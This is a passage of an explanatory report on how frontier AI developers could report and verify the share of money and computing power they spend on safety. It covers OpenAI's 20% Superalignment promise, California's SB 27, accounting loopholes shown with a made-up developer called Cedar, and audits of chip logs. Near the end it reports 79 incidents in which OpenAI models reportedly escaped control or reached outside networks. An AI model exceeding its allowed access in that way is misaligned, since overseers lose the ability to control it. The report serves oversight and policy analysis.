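Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If the last interpretation was correct, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule.

The words "secured to date" also limited the promise to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and OpenAI spread the promised 20 evenly over four years, giving the team five units a year. If OpenAI was using 250 units a year by 2026, those five would be 2% of the total.

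It was also unclear who should receive the computing power. The announcement committed it to the problem of controlling superhuman AI and said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, though many readers took the promise to be for the new team. In the summer of 2024, after five US senators asked whether the company would keep its promise, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Those efforts cover far more than research on controlling superhuman AI. Altman did not say how much OpenAI had used so far.

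OpenAI's computers would have recorded which teams used its chips and for how long, but outsiders could not see those records. PG&E's regulator could at least compare the company's spending on each program with an authorized amount. The public had only a percentage from OpenAI, with no agreed total, no definition of safety and no progress reports. It learned about the refused requests only because people who knew the team spoke to a journalist.

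### What developers publish now

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, graded nine developers on 37 indicators. None measures how much money or computing power a developer devotes to safety. The closest ones cover technical safety research and support for outside researchers.

The institute also sent the companies a survey, which included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Four companies did not, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the only three with failing overall grades. The survey therefore lacked answers from the companies that most needed scrutiny. The index reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Outsiders can more easily notice that a team is missing than judge which of two teams has more resources.

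Anthropic had a chance to publish much more when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An investor could use a safety budget to judge how it strikes that balance. But American accounting rules require a company to disclose only its total research and development costs, so a separate safety figure is voluntary.

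*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, lists ten main points. The first is that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is one commentator's interpretation, and a prospectus is written for investors. The ten points include figures for Anthropic's cash (about $131 billion) and its commitments to buy computing power (roughly $800 billion), but none for safety. One percent of those commitments would be about $8 billion, so even a small share for safety could be a very large sum.

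Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers resources for safety but does not require companies to publish what they spend. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree that their management will oversee whether the people responsible for managing serious risks have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. They also agree to give the teams that test models adequate computing budgets. These are duties about conduct, and the code sets no minimum share of spending for safety.

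A test team may need 1,000 chips for one model and 10,000 for another, so "adequate" can be a better standard than a fixed percentage, but it is also harder to check. For example, OpenAI's managers and the Superalignment team would probably have disagreed about what was adequate.

### From a third of research to California's SB 27

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They published a revised version in *Science* the following year. They wanted safety research to catch up with research on making AI more capable, but they did not provide accounting rules for telling the two apart.

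On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the bill would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources between safety research and advancing their technology. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

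Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes three categories of computing instead of two: risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. The third category matters because a company whose chatbot becomes more popular will need more chips to run it. If the report gave safety computing only as a share of the company's total, that share would fall even if the amounts used for safety and research had not changed.

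Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27 as well as AB 1, lists "minimums to spend on safety and security" among its provisions. News accounts describe the minimum as something the state could order, not a percentage fixed in the bill. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could require developers to use a percentage of their computing power to reduce risks. The office would first have to make certain findings, such as that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. According to Data Governance Signal, it would also have to consider less burdensome options.

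The bill would also cap the share of computing power that companies could devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers, which he did not name, and that the cost of the independent evaluation was undecided.

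Some employees of the affected companies welcomed the bill. Mowshowitz reports support from Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he hoped Google would support it. The commentator known as Roon liked other provisions but worried about defining the caps as shares of computing power. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared the state would carry it out poorly or too aggressively, but he now considers the situation too urgent to wait.

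None of these accounts gives the bill's definition of risk mitigation, which would largely determine what the reports told outsiders.

### One developer with three safety shares

Suppose Cedar, an imaginary frontier developer, spends $10 billion a year on research and development. It spends $200 million of this on alignment research, which is work to make AI systems do what people intend. It spends another $700 million on computer security and on testing models for dangerous abilities, and $1.6 billion on training that makes its models both safer and more useful.

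| What Cedar counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $0.2 billion | 2% |
| Alignment research, security and testing | $0.9 billion | 9% |
| All of these, plus training that makes models safer and more useful | $2.5 billion | 25% |

Cedar can defend each of these figures. Security spending belongs in the total because a thief who stole a powerful model could use it for cyberattacks. But the model is also Cedar's most valuable property, so the company would guard it even if it posed no danger to anyone else.

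The $1.6 billion is harder to classify. Developers pay people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers like those rated highly. This training can teach the model to refuse to help someone build a bomb, but it also teaches the model to follow ordinary instructions, which is much of why customers pay for it. Invoices don't show how much of the training was for safety.

The minimum of one third that Bengio and colleagues proposed would require Cedar to spend $3.33 billion. That is $830 million more than it spends now under the widest definition of safety spending, and over $3.1 billion more under the narrowest, which is nearly 16 times its current spending on alignment research.

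The widest definition can also hide a cut in alignment research. Suppose Cedar halves its spending on that research to $100 million the next year and spends $200 million more on the training that also improves its products. If its total research budget stays the same, the narrow share falls from 2% to 1%, while the wide share rises from 25% to 26%. An outsider who saw only the wide share would think Cedar was taking more care.

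SB 27's reports would measure computing power instead of money, which would change the result again. Suppose Cedar spends $150 million of its alignment budget on researchers and $50 million on computing, and its total bill for research computing is $8 billion. Alignment research would then be 2% of its research budget but only about 0.6% of its research computing. A rival that employed fewer people and ran larger experiments could report a higher share of computing while spending less overall.

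### Counting cost and computing power

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) examines a related problem with the many laws that apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of money or computing power to develop, such as the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53. A developer near the threshold would want a low count. Under a rule about the share of spending that goes to safety, it would want a high safety figure and a low total, so many of the same accounting tricks would still be useful.

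A developer can understate a project's cost by counting only its last stage. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues point out that V3 was trained partly on the outputs of R1, another DeepSeek model, and that the total left out the cost of training R1. They recommend counting everything a developer spends on a project's technical work, including data preparation and versions it later abandons. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, recommends leaving out abandoned versions, which Casper and colleagues call a loophole.

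The loophole would inflate a safety share by shrinking its denominator. Suppose Cedar uses 100 units of computing power for research, of which nine go to safety and 40 to failed attempts at building a more capable model. If it leaves the failed attempts out of the total, its reported safety share rises from 9% to 15%.

Casper and colleagues' clearest rule about safety would let developers leave work out of their totals if they do it only to reduce risks to society and it does not also make the model more capable. Without this exemption, a developer might do less to remove illegal images from training data or test for national security risks if that work would push a model over a legal threshold. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemized report that others could audit.

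Lawmakers could use the same test to decide what counts towards a safety share. None of the $1.6 billion that Cedar spends on training for both purposes would qualify, so its share could not exceed 9%. Parts of the other $900 million might not qualify either, because research into how a model works can suggest ways to improve it. The strict test excludes some work that makes models safer, but it also makes the share harder to inflate. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of work can't be cleanly separated, and that developers may present ordinary research as safety research, which is known as safetywashing.

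SB 27 would make relabelling more attractive, because a developer could use it to meet two requirements at once. Suppose Cedar devotes 10% of its computing power to risk mitigation, 60% to research and development, and 30% to customers. If the state capped research and development at 55%, Cedar could reclassify 5 percentage points of it as risk mitigation. It would then meet the cap and report a 15% safety share without changing how it uses its computing power.

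The paper also recommends separate thresholds for cost and computing power, because a developer can often exchange one for the other. For example, it can pay people to write data, which is expensive but takes no computing power, or generate data with a model, which is cheap but takes a lot. Similarly, if Cedar replaced its human safety testers with an AI model that did the same tests, its safety spending might fall while its safety computing rose. Readers of a report with both figures could tell that Cedar had changed its method, but not which method found more faults.

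Some of the numbers would have to be estimates. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model knows the price but usually not how much computing power was used. Casper and colleagues propose allowing reasonable estimates if the developer documents them, and having regulators publish guidance on methods and acceptable errors. They also propose updating the standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months, because AI development methods change quickly.

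### Why the figures could be useful

A frontier developer has an even shorter safety record to judge than an oil refinery, because it may replace its most capable model within months. If last year's model caused no catastrophe, that is only weak evidence about this year's, which may have abilities that nobody outside the company has tested. Spending figures, unlike accident records, are available before anything goes wrong.

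They could also show a change in priorities early. If OpenAI had defined its 20% promise and reported on it every month, outsiders might have noticed by late 2023 that the Superalignment team was not getting the chips it was promised, instead of finding out after the team's leaders had resigned.

A fall in safety's share of spending might matter more at an AI developer than at a factory. Suppose Cedar doubles its research budget to $20 billion and raises its spending on alignment, security and testing from $900 million to $1.5 billion. The safety share falls from 9% to 7.5%, even though safety spending has risen by two-thirds. A paint factory's share might fall only because the company opened a new office, but Cedar's extra research is likely to produce more capable models, whose dangers are less familiar. Safety work does not always need to grow as fast as research, though, since engineers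 can often reuse a test on a larger model.

As a measure of safety spending, computing power has a practical advantage over money because software already tracks its use. A large developer has more jobs than chips, so it uses a program called a scheduler to decide which job runs where. The scheduler normally records who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. These logs resemble the payroll records that gave outsiders more reliable figures for nursing home staff. A developer also cannot inflate its chip-hours by paying a sister company twice the price, the way a nursing home can inflate its spending on rent.

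Competition may strengthen the case for publishing verified figures. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of SB 27, said developers were neglecting basic safety practices because nobody had time and no company would risk falling behind. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and that some had made a pause depend on what their competitors do. If each company could see, from figures it trusted, that the others had not cut their safety work, it would have less reason to cut its own.

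### What the figures could miss

Some of the best precautions use almost no computing power. Better isolation of the test computers might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and it would have taken engineers' time rather than thousands of chips. Delaying a release until the tests are finished can also prevent harm without increasing the computing power used for safety.

Developers may also differ in effectiveness as widely as Alder and Birch. If Cedar's engineers find a way to run the same tests with half the computing power, its safety share will fall even though its models are as well tested as before. If developers had to meet a minimum share, the engineers might not bother to look for such savings.

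Chip logs are also partly subjective. A log can show that a job used 1,000 chips for six hours, but an employee usually labels the job's purpose. And although Cedar cannot inflate its chip-hours by overpaying, it can waste them. If some of its chips would otherwise be idle at night, it could use them to repeat old safety tests. The logs would correctly record a large amount of safety computing, even though nobody learned anything new from it.

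A mandatory minimum would give developers more reason to use these tricks, and the reported shares would probably cluster just above it, as American insurers' ratios did. If the state required Cedar to spend at least 10% of its research budget on safety, Cedar would need to add $100 million to its narrower total of $900 million. It could do this by relabelling about 6% of the training that serves both purposes, while an honest competitor in the same position would have to spend $100 million on new work.

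Opponents of spending figures can also argue that a regulator could count results other than serious incidents. According to Focal News, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said OpenAI had acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. By the square-root rule, the random variation in a count of 79 is about 11%. If developers used the same definition of an incident and reported how much work their agents had done, outsiders could learn more from such counts than from a budget.

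But incident counts also depend on how closely a developer monitors its agents. Figures for the computing power used for monitoring could help correct for this, as inspection hours did for mine citations. Suppose two developers' agents do the same amount of work and each developer finds 20 incidents, but one uses ten times as much computing power to look for them. The developer that used less is probably missing more incidents, unless its monitoring is much more efficient. A total for all safety work would not allow this comparison, because it would not show monitoring separately.

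### Checks on the chip logs

The most important check on relabelling would be a definition of safety spending written by someone other than the developers. Reporting alignment research, testing, monitoring, security and dual-purpose training on separate lines would also help. Readers could then calculate their own totals, and Cedar could not hide a cut in alignment research behind an increase in training that improved its products. If Cedar moved an activity between lines, it could publish the old and new figures side by side, as California's regulator required PG&E to do when it moved wildfire costs into a new account.

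An evaluator could then compare the reported total with the chip-hours available. Suppose Cedar owns or rents 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Cedar reports 6 million for risk mitigation, 40 million for research and development, and 20 million for customers. That leaves 6 million chip-hours unexplained, as many as it reported for risk mitigation. The chips may have been idle or under repair, or Cedar may have left out failed experiments. The evaluator could check the number of chips against purchase records and cloud companies' bills, which are harder for Cedar to change than its own labels.

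To check the labels, the evaluator could take a random sample of jobs from the logs and look at what each one did. A fairly small sample can reveal widespread relabelling. If 5% of the jobs labelled as safety are really something else, the chance of finding none of them in a random sample of 60 is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so the evaluator has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Jobs that use more chips should have a greater chance of selection, because one mislabelled training run can matter more than thousands of small tests. The evaluator must also choose the sample. If Cedar chose it, the calculation would be worthless.

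Sampling works best when the right label is obvious. An evaluator can tell that a job trained a model to write better code, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an experiment was alignment research. They could record how often they disagreed to give readers some idea of how uncertain the share was. When tests are repeated on idle chips, evaluators could check whether the model or the test had changed since the last run.

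None of these checks would show whether the safety work succeeded. To judge that, an evaluator would need to know what the tests found and what managers did about it, including whether they released a model before its tests had finished. A list of refused requests for chips would also be useful, because a low safety share might mean either that the safety team needed little computing power or that managers had refused its requests, as Kahn's sources said happened at OpenAI.
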